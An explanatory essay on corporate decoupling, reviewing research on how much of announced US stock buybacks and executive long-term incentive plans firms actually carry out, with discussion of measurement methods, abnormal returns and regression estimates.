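# Announced but Unimplemented Corporate Programs: When Firms Fail to Do What They Announce

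## How a firm can announce a program and not carry it out

Companies regularly announce programs and then carry them out only in part or not at all. A board might authorize the purchase of ten million of its company's shares, see the share price rise on the news, and find two years later that managers have bought one million. Another board might adopt a plan that ties the chief executive's pay to long-run profit, describe the plan to shareholders, and never make an award under it. Organizational researchers call this gap between a firm's formally adopted policy and its practice *decoupling*. *Recoupling* occurs when the firm later brings its practice into line with the policy.

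The idea that an organization can announce a program and not carry it out comes from the sociology of the 1970s. For about two decades researchers illustrated it mostly with schools, colleges and other single organizations. In the 1990s some of them began to count how often it happened across hundreds of large US corporations, using stock buybacks and executive incentive plans. Their findings about when firms follow through are useful outside finance, because with many other corporate promises the firm also commits in public, benefits early, and does the work (or doesn't) where few outsiders can see. This is also true of the safety rules that developers of the most capable AI models publish for themselves.

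### Structure for outsiders, work as before

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organizations have so much formal structure, such as departments, job titles, written policies and programs. Field researchers kept finding organizations in which people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and kept inspection too vague to provide much coordination. These findings conflicted with the usual explanation, that structure coordinates work.

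The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that much of an organization's structure comes from outside it. Law, professional training and public opinion create strong expectations about what a proper organization has, and an organization without those things looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind these expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work, not because the beliefs are false. A No Smoking sign helps protect an organization against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Econometric forecasts can make a company's plans more credible to investors even if nobody reads or believes them. The organization gains legitimacy, which means that outsiders accept it as a proper organization of its kind and so fund it, lend to it and refrain from questioning its conduct.

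The structures that outsiders expect may be expensive and poorly suited to an organization's work, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. An organization that refused the structures, or openly admitted that they do not fit, would lose support. It could promise reform, but that would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan thought the more stable solution was to keep the structures and separate the work from them. Managers delegate activities to professionals without monitoring them closely, and they state goals vaguely or in terms of categories. A hospital, for example, commits to treating patients but pays little attention to how many it cures.

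Decoupling depends on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence and good faith. Employees assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments accept credentials and stated goals at face value, partly because an inspection would imply distrust. Decoupled organizations therefore try to minimize inspection, often with help from outside constituents. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought committed staff often made things work informally, and they took no position on whether society was worse off as a result.

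They also expected it to be more common where outsiders cannot easily judge an organization's output. A customer can inspect a car, and a government can take legal action against a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. When outsiders can judge the output, organizations survive by being efficient, so their structure stays close to the work. Otherwise, survival depends more on looking properly run. Raynard, Johnson and Greenwood (2014), in *Institutional Theory and Strategic Management*, give accountancy as an example. Firms present the work as a rigorous science, which conceals how much of it is subjective judgment.

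In this account managers often do not decide to conform at all. As Raynard and colleagues put it, they simply do it, because they recognize no alternative. That leaves little room for explaining why two firms under the same pressure behave differently. The organization theorist Christine Oliver reopened the question in 1991 with a typology of responses to outside pressure, running from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation, which means trying to change the expectations themselves. Two of these matter most here. A firm *acquiesces* when it adopts the policy that outsiders want and puts it into practice. It *avoids* the pressure when it adopts the policy and leaves its practice alone. From the outside, on the day of the announcement, the two look identical. (Reviewers differ over the label. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*,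 treat decoupling as a form of compromise. The behavior is the same under either name.)

### What case studies could not settle

The early evidence for decoupling came from close observation of single organizations. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe two of the better-known cases. At a small liberal arts college in the United States, the affirmative action officer issued policies that matched the law but still exercised a great deal of flexibility in hiring. At Swedish Rail, managers expected a radical reform to bring near chaos, but were surprised to find that train traffic was hardly affected and operational supervisors had hardly noticed the reform. The managers also found it easier to decide on reform because operating departments cooperated as long as it left their work alone.

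Cases like these show that decoupling happens, but not under what conditions, because a study of one organization that decoupled offers no comparison with organizations that did not. In larger statistical studies, researchers counted which firms adopted a new policy and assumed that adopters carried it out.

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures differed in how and why their practices departed from their stated policies. Where a firm did not coordinate its response centrally, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes just emerged. An unexecuted program is therefore not always a deception, and counting transactions cannot show whether it was. But 17 firms are too few to estimate how much each of several conditions contributes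 when all of them vary at once.

To measure decoupling, the gap between what firms announce and what they do, a researcher needs a policy that hundreds of firms have adopted in roughly the same form. The policy must promise a specific number, and there must be a record of what each firm did. Affirmative action policies lack such a number, so there is no agreed point at which flexibility in hiring becomes failure to implement. Stock buybacks and executive incentive plans meet both requirements, which is the main reason they dominate the quantitative research on decoupling.

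### A buyback from approval to purchase

In a buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors. It then retires them or holds them as treasury stock, which has no vote and no claim on the company's cash until the company reissues it. Companies usually do this through an open-market repurchase program, buying shares on the stock exchange much as any investor would.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) describes how a stock buyback program comes about. Corporate staff draft a written plan with a rationale, a number of shares and a source of funds, and present it to the board of directors, which approves it. The company releases parts of the plan to the press. Managers then decide whether and when to buy. The plan contains no purchase dates, and approval does not oblige the company to buy any shares. Management can stop after buying a small fraction of the announced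 number. *Stock Buyback Motivations and Consequences* (Chen and Obizhaeva, 2022) cites an estimate that the median US program was less than half completed.

Companies once avoided buying their own shares on the open market for fear of breaking the law against price manipulation. In 1982 the US securities regulator, the SEC, adopted Rule 10b-18, which protects a company from liability for manipulation if its purchases meet conditions on manner, timing, price and volume. According to Chen and Obizhaeva, the value of US repurchases tripled within a year.

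A company can commit itself to buying back shares. In a tender offer, it offers to buy a specified number of shares at a fixed price or one set by auction, and it must honor the offer. In an accelerated repurchase, it signs a contract with a financial intermediary, typically a bank, and gets the shares at once. A company that announces an open-market program instead has therefore chosen a looser commitment. It may have good reasons, since managers can then wait for a lower price or hold off when cash is short. An unfinished buyback counts as decoupling here because it is a gap between policy and practice, but the gap alone is not enough to infer anyone's intentions.

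Westphal and Zajac measured execution as the number of shares a firm repurchased in a year divided by the number available for repurchase under the plan that year. Suppose a board authorizes 10 million shares. If the firm buys 2 million in the first year, it scores 20 percent. If it buys 4 million of the remaining 8 million in the second year, it scores 50 percent. Other researchers prefer a cumulative figure, the *completion rate*, which in this example is 60 percent after two years. The two measures can differ considerably for the same firm.

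### An incentive plan from adoption to grant

A long-term incentive plan, or LTIP, grants executives shares or cash if they meet performance goals over several years. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, describe the usual design. The goals concern profitability and run for three to six years. Executives receive either performance shares, whose value depends on the share price at the end of the period, or performance units, whose dollar value the firm fixes at the start. By contrast, an executive can exercise an ordinary stock option whether or not the company has met any target. Economists favored LTIPs partly because they tie pay to targets, since a share price can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the manager.

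The firm announces the plan, often with an explanation, in its proxy statement, the document that US companies send to shareholders before a vote at the annual meeting. Alcoa's, for example, told shareholders that the board had decided to put a larger part of management's pay at risk. The firm reserves shares for the plan, and the directors may or may not then make grants to executives. Later proxy statements show whether they did. Reserving shares gives the chief executive no incentive until the directors make a grant.

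Researchers can score a long-term incentive plan (LTIP) in two ways. They can call it a *substantive adoption* if the firm made any grants under it and a *symbolic* one if it made none. By that test, more than half of the plans in Westphal and Zajac's data were symbolic. Or they can calculate the proportion of reserved shares that the firm did not grant, so a firm that reserved a million shares and granted 250,000 would have a decoupling score of 0.75. The second measure also gives a high score to plans with only trivial grants, which the first would count as substantive.

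### Why investors wanted both

Buybacks and LTIPs spread in the same period because firms adopted both in response to the same complaint. In the 1980s large investors, such as pension funds, and their allies in the business press argued that the managers of big American companies were not accountable to their shareholders. Investors founded the Council of Institutional Investors and the United Shareholders Association in that decade.

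Economists describe shareholders as principals who hire managers as their agents, and agents have interests of their own. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard definition of the resulting *agency costs*, which are the sum of what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the losses that remain after both. Jensen later pointed to *free cash flow*, the cash a company has left after paying for every worthwhile investment, as a particular danger. Shareholders would like to have this cash, but he argued that managers would rather keep it and use it to make the company bigger, since bigger companies bring their executives higher pay and more prestige.

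A buyback returns free cash to shareholders before managers can spend it on an ill-judged acquisition. An LTIP ties managers' pay to results that shareholders care about. Announcing either one could therefore be taken as proof that a firm was controlling its agency costs, and many firms made such announcements. Among the 412 large and medium-sized US companies in their buyback study, Westphal and Zajac counted 148 repurchase plans over a five-year period and then 544 between September 1986 and December 1990. Investors were still pressing for buybacks in 1997, when DuPont's chief financial officer told *Forbes* that "many institutions push us to buy back stock."

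Executives disliked these programs for the same features that attracted investors. A completed buyback takes cash out of executives' control, and an LTIP with real grants makes their income less certain. Adopting a program without using it avoids both effects, and Westphal and Zajac suggest that adoption could also relieve the pressure for changes executives would like even less, such as a stronger board or their own replacement. A competing account of buybacks, in which the announcement is good news because it reveals that managers think the shares are undervalued, does little to explain the programs that stall. Managers who thought so would have every reason to go ahead and buy.

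### Reading an abnormal return and a coefficient

Most of the evidence on these programs comes from two statistics. One measures how investors reacted to an announcement, and the other relates a firm's characteristics to whether it followed through.

The *abnormal return* is the part of a share's price change around an event that movements in the whole market do not explain. To calculate it, researchers use a period before the event to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a share tends to rise or fall 1.2 percent for each 1 percent move in the market. If the market gains 1 percent on the day the company announces a buyback and the share gains 3.2 percent, the abnormal return is 3.2 minus 1.2, or 2 percent. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $100 million.

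A single abnormal return proves little, because a share's price may move on any day for reasons unrelated to the announcement, including other news the company released that morning. Researchers therefore average over many announcements, often adding up the abnormal returns for a few days around each one. Even a reliable average measures what investors believed at the time, not whether the company later bought any shares, so it has to be compared with the record of actual purchases.

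A *regression coefficient* is an estimate of how much an outcome differs between firms that differ by one unit on one characteristic and are alike on the others in the analysis. For example, a study of buyback programs might relate the percentage of announced shares that each firm bought to the firm's cash flow, its size, and a score for the chief executive's power over the board. If the coefficient on the power score is −8, a firm that scores one point higher than another with the same cash flow and size would be expected to buy 8 percentage points less of what it announced, such as 42 percent instead of 50.

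Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance. Researchers commonly call a coefficient statistically significant when it is at least about twice the size of its standard error, because an estimate that far from zero would turn up in fewer than one sample in twenty if there were no relationship. The −8 is significant if its standard error is 3, but if its standard error is 6, researchers can't distinguish an effect from noise.

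The same finding can appear as a minus in one table and a plus in another, because one researcher may measure the percentage bought and another the percentage left unbought. The sizes of coefficients are also hard to compare, since a one-point difference on a power score is not equivalent to a one-dollar difference in cash flow. When the outcome is a yes or no, as with LTIP grants, the usual methods produce coefficients that are not in percentage points. A significant coefficient also does not establish a cause. Powerful chief executives might be more common in firms that are short of good managers, or in declining industries, and if the analysis leaves out such a factor, the coefficient on power will include some of that factor's effect.

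## How much of an announced buyback is actually bought

Estimates of how much US companies buy of the shares they announce differ by a factor of about two, even for programs from the same decade. The usual reference, Stephens and Weisbach's *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998), followed 450 programs from 1981 to 1990 and found that companies bought, on average, 74 to 82 percent of the announced shares within three years. Figures that Westphal and Zajac published in 2001, for programs adopted between 1986 and 1990, imply no more than about 45 percent over five years. Part of the disagreement comes from choices in how the completion rate is calculated.

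### The choices inside a completion rate

Boards authorize some programs in shares and others in dollars, and the unit can change the completion rate. Suppose a board authorizes $100 million when the share price is $50, which is enough for 2 million shares. If the price then rises to $80 and the company spends the whole sum, it gets 1.25 million shares, so it has completed 100 percent of the program in dollars but 62.5 percent in shares. If the price had fallen to $40 instead, the same spending would have bought 2.5 million shares, or 125 percent. Altobelli (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of Corporate Stock Repurchases*, had to convert between dollars and shares for a sample of 1,005 programs from 1984 to 1992. The study used the share price four days before the announcement for the authorization and the average price in each quarter for the purchases.

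The share of a buyback that is completed also depends on how long a study tracks it, since a company's total purchases can only grow over time. Altobelli allowed one year after the quarter of the announcement, Stephens and Weisbach three, and Westphal and Zajac five. Chen and Obizhaeva cite a finding that 24 percent of US programs between 1985 and 2012 involved no purchases in the fiscal year of the announcement. A company that announces in the last month of its fiscal year has only a few weeks to start buying, so a lack of purchases that year doesn't mean it abandoned the program.

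The hardest part is finding out how much the company bought. Until 2004 US companies did not have to report their purchases under a program, and *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases* notes that no US rule requires them to announce that a program is complete, whereas Japanese companies do announce it. Researchers therefore had to infer purchases from other records, such as the fall in shares outstanding. If a company buys back 3 million shares and issues 2 million to employees who exercise stock options, its share count falls by only 1 million, and this method misses two-thirds of the buyback. In Altobelli's sample, the average fall in shares outstanding was less than a fifth of average purchases.

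The other common method uses the amount a company reports spending on its own stock in its cash-flow statement. This avoids the problem of new shares but counts too much, because the total can include preferred stock and also includes shares that employees hand back to cover the tax on their stock awards. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani (2025) calculated in *Essays in Finance* that a researcher using these totals would wrongly count 19 percent of the companies that bought nothing under their program in the first quarter as buyers. Compustat, the standard database of company accounts, also understates some purchases. When a company reports its purchases in thousands of shares, Compustat sometimes records the number as single shares and rounds it down to zero.

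Companies also announce new programs before the old ones have ended. Bargeron, Bonaime and Thomas (2017), in *The Timing and Source of Long-Run Returns Following Repurchases*, collected 19,498 authorizations from 1979 to 2010. The same firm authorized another program within a year in nearly a quarter of cases, and within three years in nearly half. If a company announces a buyback of 1 million shares in January and another of 1 million in October, then buys 1 million in total, a researcher who counts every purchase toward every open program will find two completed programs, although the company bought half the shares it announced.

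Some companies merge, fail or have gaps in their records before the window for measuring purchases closes. Entering zeros for the missing data assumes that these companies bought nothing, but leaving them out limits the average to companies that survived with complete records. Altobelli left them out, then recalculated purchases over shorter windows using every company that still had data, and got almost the same results.

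### Estimates based on what companies spent

Stephens and Weisbach give a range because they had to estimate purchases from indirect records, and different methods produced different averages. Some companies bought several times the number of shares they had announced, and others bought a small fraction. Chen and Obizhaeva attribute to the same study the estimate that the median program was less than half completed. If so, a minority of very heavy buyers must have pulled the average up.

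Altobelli's results for largely the same years are similarly skewed but much higher. The median company bought 98.6 percent of the announced shares over the four quarters after the announcement quarter, and the mean was 191 percent. A median near 100 percent after one year is hard to reconcile with a median below 50 percent after three, since companies should have bought more by the end of the longer period. The median below 50 percent comes secondhand, so the average of 74 to 82 percent is the safer figure to quote from Stephens and Weisbach.

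Between 50 and 60 percent of Altobelli's programs reached their full authorization within the year. About a third were less than half done, and about 10 percent of the companies had bought nothing. Programs for less than 5 percent of a company's shares were more likely to be completed. Overlap explains some of the high completion rate. Of the companies, 256 announced another program or a tender offer within 15 months, and without them the share of completed programs drops to between 40 and 50 percent. The results also depend heavily on whether purchases in the quarter of the announcement are counted. Among the remaining 749 companies, the median authorization was 5.8 percent of shares outstanding, and the median purchase was just under 5.8 percent with that quarter and 4.1 percent without it. Quarterly accounts don't show how many of that quarter's purchases came before the announcement.

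The most favorable count comes from Birinyi Associates, a stock-market research firm. *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, by Baker, Veit and Powell, reports that Birinyi found 1,155 repurchase announcements between 1984 and 1995 and 997 companies that completed them, or 86 percent. The count is hard to interpret because Baker and colleagues report it without defining completion. It also covers fewer than one in five authorizations, since the yearly totals in Bargeron and colleagues add up to more than 6,000 over the same years.

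In early 2000, Baker and colleagues also surveyed the top financial officers of 642 firms that had recently announced buybacks, and 218 replied. Of the 216 who answered the question, 28.7 percent said that since 1995 their firm had announced a buyback and then bought fewer shares. This is lower than in Altobelli's data, where around half of programs were unfinished after a year. But two-thirds of the firms did not reply, and those that had fallen short had the least reason to reply. Some of the programs were also still running, and 17 percent of respondents expected their latest one to take more than two years.

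### The arithmetic of nine percent a year

Westphal and Zajac recorded five yearly figures for each of 544 buyback plans. On average, companies bought 9 percent of the shares still available under a plan each year.

The five-year completion rate depends on what the 9 percent is measured against. If a company buys 9 percent of the remaining shares each year, 91 percent of the original number are left after one year and 0.91⁵, or 62 percent, after five, so it has bought 38 percent. If it buys 9 percent of the original number each year, it has bought 45 percent.

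The 45 percent is an upper limit, whatever the timing of the purchases. The number of shares still available never exceeds the number first announced, so a year's purchases are at least as large a percentage of the available shares as of the original total. If they average 9 percent of the available shares over five years, they average at most 9 percent of the original total, or at most 45 percent over the whole period.

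The yearly figures again vary widely around their mean, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Because the rate can't fall below zero and its standard deviation is well above its mean, there must be many years with little or no buying and a few with a great deal.

Three other averages in the same study are similar. To test whether directors carry habits from one board to another, Westphal and Zajac measured how much of their announced buybacks connected companies had left unbought. The average was 59 percent at companies that shared a director with a given firm, 61 percent at companies linked to it through the board of a bank or other financial institution, and 57 percent for the firm's own earlier programs. Companies had therefore bought between 39 and 43 percent on average. The figures for connected companies cover the previous five years, so some of those programs may have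 been too recent to finish. But the figure for a firm's own programs goes back ten years and is only slightly better.

This total is about half of the 74 to 82 percent in Stephens and Weisbach, and the gap would probably be wider over equal periods. At 9 percent a year, companies would complete only 25 to 27 percent in three years. The actual three-year figure is probably higher, because companies tend to buy most in the first year, but it cannot exceed the 45 percent total.

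### What could account for the gap

One possible explanation for the gap is the mix of years. Both samples come mainly from the 1980s, but the Westphal and Zajac plans start in September 1986, so more of the sample falls around the stock market crash of October 1987, when many companies announced buybacks in a hurry. Bargeron and colleagues list 844 authorizations in 1987, up from 198 in 1986. Altobelli found that companies announcing in the last quarter of 1987 bought significantly less than others. But programs from 1987 made up 22 percent of Altobelli's sample, and about half of that sample was still complete within a year, so the crash can explain at most a small part of the gap.

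Accounting for program type widens the gap between the two studies. About 13 percent of the Westphal and Zajac plans were tender offers, which a company must honor. If companies completed all of those, tender offers account for 13 of the 45 percentage points, and the open-market programs averaged at most about 37 percent. Stephens and Weisbach studied only open-market programs and found a figure twice as high.

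A more promising explanation is how the estimates treat companies that bought more than they announced. If one company buys nothing and another buys 160 percent of its authorization, their average completion rate is 80 percent, but it falls to 50 percent if purchases above the authorized amount are excluded. The Westphal and Zajac measure concerns shares available under the plan, so it should exclude them. If the 74 to 82 percent estimate includes the heaviest buyers at their full rates, that would raise it, and including purchases made under a later program or outside any program would raise it further.

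The source of the purchase records probably matters as much. Stephens and Weisbach used company accounts. Westphal and Zajac used the Securities Data Company, a commercial database of corporate transactions, and checked and supplemented its records with newspapers, Reuters and a trade magazine. Companies tell the press when they adopt a program, since that is when the share price benefits, but they say much less about what follows. Of the 8,091 programs that Bargeron and colleagues inferred to be complete, companies announced the completion of only 2,044, or about a quarter. If the data counted unreported purchases as zero, the average would fall. To bring a true rate of 78 percent down to 45, the records would have to miss about two-fifths of the shares companies bought. That is a large fraction, but not implausible given how few completions companies announced.

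Westphal and Zajac explain that they worked to reduce missing data, but not what they entered where no record of a purchase existed. Only comparing the same programs under both methods would show how much of the difference this explains. The answer also matters for the study's main question, which was what kind of firm leaves a program unexecuted. If the missing purchases are scattered at random, the 9 percent is too low, but comparisons between firms can still be sound. If the firms that Westphal and Zajac expected to decouple were also the ones that told the press least, some of the apparent decoupling is actually unreported purchases.

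### Programs since 2004

Since March 2004, US companies have had to disclose their monthly share repurchases in their quarterly and annual SEC filings, including how many shares they bought under announced programs and how much of each authorization remains. Researchers therefore no longer need to guess which purchases belong to which program. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani collected these disclosures for 10,112 open-market programs that 3,890 companies announced between 2004 and 2019, and measured completion as the fraction of the initial authorization the company had used.

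| Time since authorization | Lowest tenth at or below | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Top quarter at or above | Top tenth at or above | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 3% | 12% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 1 year | 0% | 15% | 40% | 63% | 76% | 41% |
| 2 years | 13% | 33% | 49% | 73% | 87% | 51% |
| 3 years | 15% | 40% | 56% | 79% | 91% | 57% |

An earlier hand-collected dataset covering 2004 to 2010 gave averages within about two to four percentage points of these at each anniversary. Companies do most of their buying in the first year and then slow down sharply. The mean and the median are close together, unlike in the older studies, because purchases under one program can't exceed 100 percent of it.

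The three-year average of 57 percent falls between the two older estimates. Companies completed more of their programs once they had to disclose purchases, so the average for the 1980s, measured in the same way, was probably below 57 percent. That would put it closer to Westphal and Zajac's estimate than to Stephens and Weisbach's.

But the newer figures also have problems. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani kept only companies with analyst forecasts for four years after the announcement, which removes many that failed or were acquired. The top of the distribution also looks too low, with fewer than one program in ten getting much beyond 91 percent within three years. Bargeron and colleagues, using cash-flow data for 14,710 authorizations up to 2010, inferred that 55 percent were complete by then. Their method is imperfect and missed 282 completions that companies had announced, but the 2,044 announced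 completions it did match are by themselves 14 percent of all the authorizations.

The most likely reason is that the table, as Choubdaran Varnosfaderani describes it, covers the programs active at each date. If programs left the calculation once companies finished them, the averages at two and three years mainly reflect the slower companies and understate overall completion. The evidence as a whole suggests that US companies buy somewhat more than half of what they announce within three years, with an uncertainty of at least ten percentage points in either direction.

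Completion rates are lower in Canada and the United Kingdom than in the United States. Chen and Obizhaeva cite a median of 28.6 percent for Canada and an estimate of 37 percent for the United Kingdom, compared with 40 percent after one year in the recent US data. The Canadian data are good because companies must report their purchases every month and their programs last one year.

### When an unused option counts as decoupling

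An open-market program does not oblige a company to buy, so none of these percentages is a failure rate. Someone has to decide how large a shortfall counts as a gap between policy and practice.

Westphal and Zajac treated decoupling as a matter of degree, measured by the completion rate. A company that buys 80 percent of the shares it announced has decoupled less than one that buys 60 percent, and there is no cutoff at which decoupling begins. This works well for comparing how much of their programs companies carry out, but it can't be used to count symbolic programs.

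The easiest threshold to defend for calling a buyback unimplemented is zero purchases, as in the studies that call adoption of an incentive plan symbolic when the firm made no grants. The number of companies below that threshold depends on how much time has passed since the announcement. At one year, Choubdaran Varnosfaderani puts the share of programs without a single purchase at 10 percent in one passage and 14 percent in others. By the second anniversary, a company at the 10th percentile had bought 13 percent of its authorization, so complete inaction had become rare. The threshold is also easy to pass, since a company that buys only 1 percent of its authorization counts as having used the program.

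The alternative is to compare companies with one another. All of them were equally free not to buy, so their typical behavior shows how much companies usually buy after an announcement, and a company far below that level stands out. But some companies will always be in the bottom tenth, even if every company's completion rate improves, and a comparison can't show why a company stopped buying. A reasonable approach is to combine the two rules, treating almost no purchases after two or three years as decoupling and everything above that as a matter of degree. By this standard, a company that has bought 200,000 of its 10 million authorized shares after three years has not carried out its program, whatever its reasons, while one that has bought 6 million is slightly above average.

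## Executive incentive plans that were adopted and never used

About half of the large US companies that adopted a long-term incentive plan between 1985 and 1991 never made an award under it, whereas few buyback programs go completely unused. This makes incentive plans a good way to test whether investors reward companies for using a plan or only for announcing one.

### Which companies left their plans unused

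Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, tracked adoption and use separately at 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. They found that a substantial number adopted a plan but made no grants under it, or made grants so small that they hardly affected anyone's pay.

Plans were especially likely to go unused where the chief executive had a lot of influence over the board. Directors decide on the grants, so a chief executive under pressure from investors can accept a new plan and count on friendly directors not to make any awards. Later research found that firms with unused plans were also more likely to announce buybacks and not carry them out.

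Companies that had been performing poorly were also more likely to leave a plan unused. Poor results bring complaints from shareholders, which give the board a reason to adopt a plan. Poor results also make the plan less attractive to executives, because a struggling company may miss its profit goals.

### Early and late adopters

Companies that adopted incentive plans early were more likely to use them than companies that adopted late. Organization researchers usually explain such a pattern with an argument from Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities. Adopting a new practice wins little approval, so most early adopters take it up because they expect it to help them. As the practice spreads, outsiders begin to expect it of any well-run organization. Many late adopters therefore want the approval but have little interest in the practice, and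 they can get the approval by adopting the practice without using it.

The reasons companies gave for their plans changed over the same period. Zajac and Westphal (1995) studied these reasons in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, using 15 years of proxy statements. More than 90 percent of the companies that explained a new plan said only that it would help keep scarce managers, align executives with shareholders, or both. Keeping managers was the more common reason early on, while aligning executives with shareholders was the most common in the 1980s. Early adopters, who were more likely to use their plans, were therefore less likely than later ones to describe them as serving shareholders.

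The evidence on why companies adopt these plans is weaker than the evidence on whether they use them. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 2009 study by Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss in which early and late adopters alike expected a practice to improve both their performance and their standing. If that holds for incentive plans too, a company's adoption date is weak evidence of why it adopted. Late adopters may also have been late because a powerful chief executive resisted the plan, which would explain the lack of grants too.

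### Half the plans, and no late starters

Westphal and Zajac used a smaller sample in their 1998 study of what companies gained from unused plans. It consisted of the 408 large and medium-sized companies in the 1982 Forbes and Fortune 500 lists that had complete data on their boards, executive pay and share prices. These companies did not differ significantly from the companies left out in sales or profitability. Westphal and Zajac searched proxy statements for new plans from 1985 to 1991. They excluded amendments to existing plans and plans that offered only restricted stock, because executives receive restricted stock regardless of the company's performance.

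Of the 197 adoptions in the study, companies announced grants under the plan in 95 cases and announced none in the other 102. The grants averaged 26 percent of total pay but ranged from 2 to 93 percent, so a few of the companies counted as using their plans barely used them.

A company that made no grants in the first year might have made some later, so Westphal and Zajac checked every plan from its adoption to the end of their study period. Every company that ever made grants had announced the first ones in the same proxy statement as the plan. This makes sense, since a company that intends to use a plan has no obvious reason to wait. The data end in 1992, so a company that adopted a plan in 1991 had only about a year to make a late start. But companies that adopted plans in the mid-1980s had six or seven years, and none of them started late.

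Non-use on this scale may have been specific to that period, because performance shares are now part of executive pay at nearly every large US company. The share of S&P 500 companies using them rose from 75.7 percent in 2012 to 95.4 percent in 2024, according to pay consultancy figures quoted by the CHRO Association, a trade group for heads of human resources.

### How share prices responded

Westphal and Zajac measured abnormal returns around the date each company mailed the proxy statement announcing its plan. They compared each company with others whose shares usually respond about as strongly to market movements. The table shows the average abnormal returns, in percent, and the number of plans in each group. The "shareholder explanation" is a statement that the plan would align executives' interests with those of shareholders.

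| Days around the mailing date | All unused plans (102) | All used plans (95) | Unused, with shareholder explanation (53) | Used, with shareholder explanation (44) | Unused, without it (49) | Used, without it (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 2.83 | 2.15 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| −5 to +5 | 1.79 | 2.12 | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| −5 to +25 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
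| −5 to +385 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Over the two days ending with the mailing date, companies that would never use their plans gained 2.13 percent, and those that would use them gained 1.85 percent. About a year later the average gains were 1.96 percent for unused plans and 1.59 percent for used ones.

The shareholder explanation made a bigger difference to gains than the grants did. Three student coders looked for it in the proxy statements, agreed in 95 percent of cases, and found it in about half of the statements. Over two days, companies with unused plans gained 2.83 percent if they gave the explanation and 1.37 percent if they didn't. Over the year, they gained 2.53 and 0.91 percent, respectively. Companies that gave only some other explanation, such as keeping good managers, had no significant gain.

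The explanation would not have helped an investor tell which plans would be used, since it accompanied 52 percent of the unused plans and 46 percent of the used ones. The 1995 study had also found that plans with the explanation did not differ in their terms from plans without it. Later research suggests that chief executives may benefit personally from similar language. *Pay for Talk* analyzed letters to shareholders from 334 US firms and found that chief executives who used more shareholder-value language received higher pay, particularly where shareholder activism was stronger.

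### How far to trust the return figures

Some numbers in the table are inconsistent with one another, at least in the digitized copy of the paper, so they don't all deserve the same weight. Weighted by group size, the 31-day returns of 2.19 percent for used plans with the explanation and 0.73 percent for those without it should average 1.41 percent, but the table lists 0.86 percent. The two-day figures agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

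The one-year figures are weak for a different reason. Westphal and Zajac tested each average by dividing it by its standard deviation, which they estimated from 238 days of returns. Chance movements in a share price accumulate, so the standard deviation for a year should be more than ten times that for two days. In the table the two are almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.84 percentage points for unused plans. If a large company's shares typically end the year 20 percent above or below what the market's movement would predict, the error from chance alone in an average of 102 companies would be about 2 percentage points. That is as large as the reported gain, so the one-year returns cannot establish that the gain lasted.

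Westphal and Zajac's test of the explanation's effect is also inconsistent with their tests of each group's average. For the difference between unused plans with and without the explanation, they report t-statistics (the difference divided by its standard error) of 8.69 or more, when about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance. The 8.69 follows from the two-day figures only if their standard deviations measure how much individual companies differ. But in testing each group's average, Westphal and Zajac use the same numbers as the standard error of that average. If they are standard errors, the difference of 1.46 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.2 and could easily be due to chance.

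A regression in the paper's appendix gives better evidence. It covers all 197 adoptions and controls for the board's power, earlier stock option grants, the year of adoption and the share of the company that institutional investors owned. The estimated effect of the shareholder explanation on the two-day return is 1.8 percentage points (standard error 0.6), so the explanation does seem to have mattered. The estimated return is 0.4 points lower for unused plans than for used ones (standard error 0.7). That is consistent with no difference, but also with investors valuing unused plans up to about 1.8 points less. The same standard error implies an uncertainty of roughly half a point in each group's average, so the gain of about 2 percent for unused plans is unlikely to be chance.

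### Adoption in place of board reform

Adopting a plan may also have relieved the pressure for a stronger board. In many American companies the chief executive also chaired the board, which is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Large pension funds pressed companies to separate the two jobs. Westphal and Zajac tested whether companies that had recently adopted an incentive plan were less likely to do so.

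For each company and year, they estimated how the likelihood of separating the jobs depended on whether the company had adopted a plan in the previous three years. The coefficient for unused plans was −0.825 (standard error 0.372). Coefficients in this kind of model are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so companies with unused plans had about 56 percent lower odds of separating the jobs than companies with no new plan (e^−0.825 ≈ 0.44).

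The separation rate in the data was about 5 percent a year. Odds 56 percent lower correspond to a rate of about 2.3 percent a year, or about 7 percent over three years instead of 14. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9 percent to 79 percent lower odds.

For plans that were used, the coefficient was −1.079, or 66 percent lower odds of change. Zajac and Westphal (1994), in *The Costs and Benefits of Managerial Incentives and Monitoring*, had argued from data on more than 400 large US corporations that a company can control its managers through either incentives or board supervision, and that firms relying more on one tend to rely less on the other. This explains part of the result, since directors who have tied the chief executive's pay to results have less need of an independent chair. It doesn't explain why companies that adopted plans but never made a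 grant were also less likely to change.

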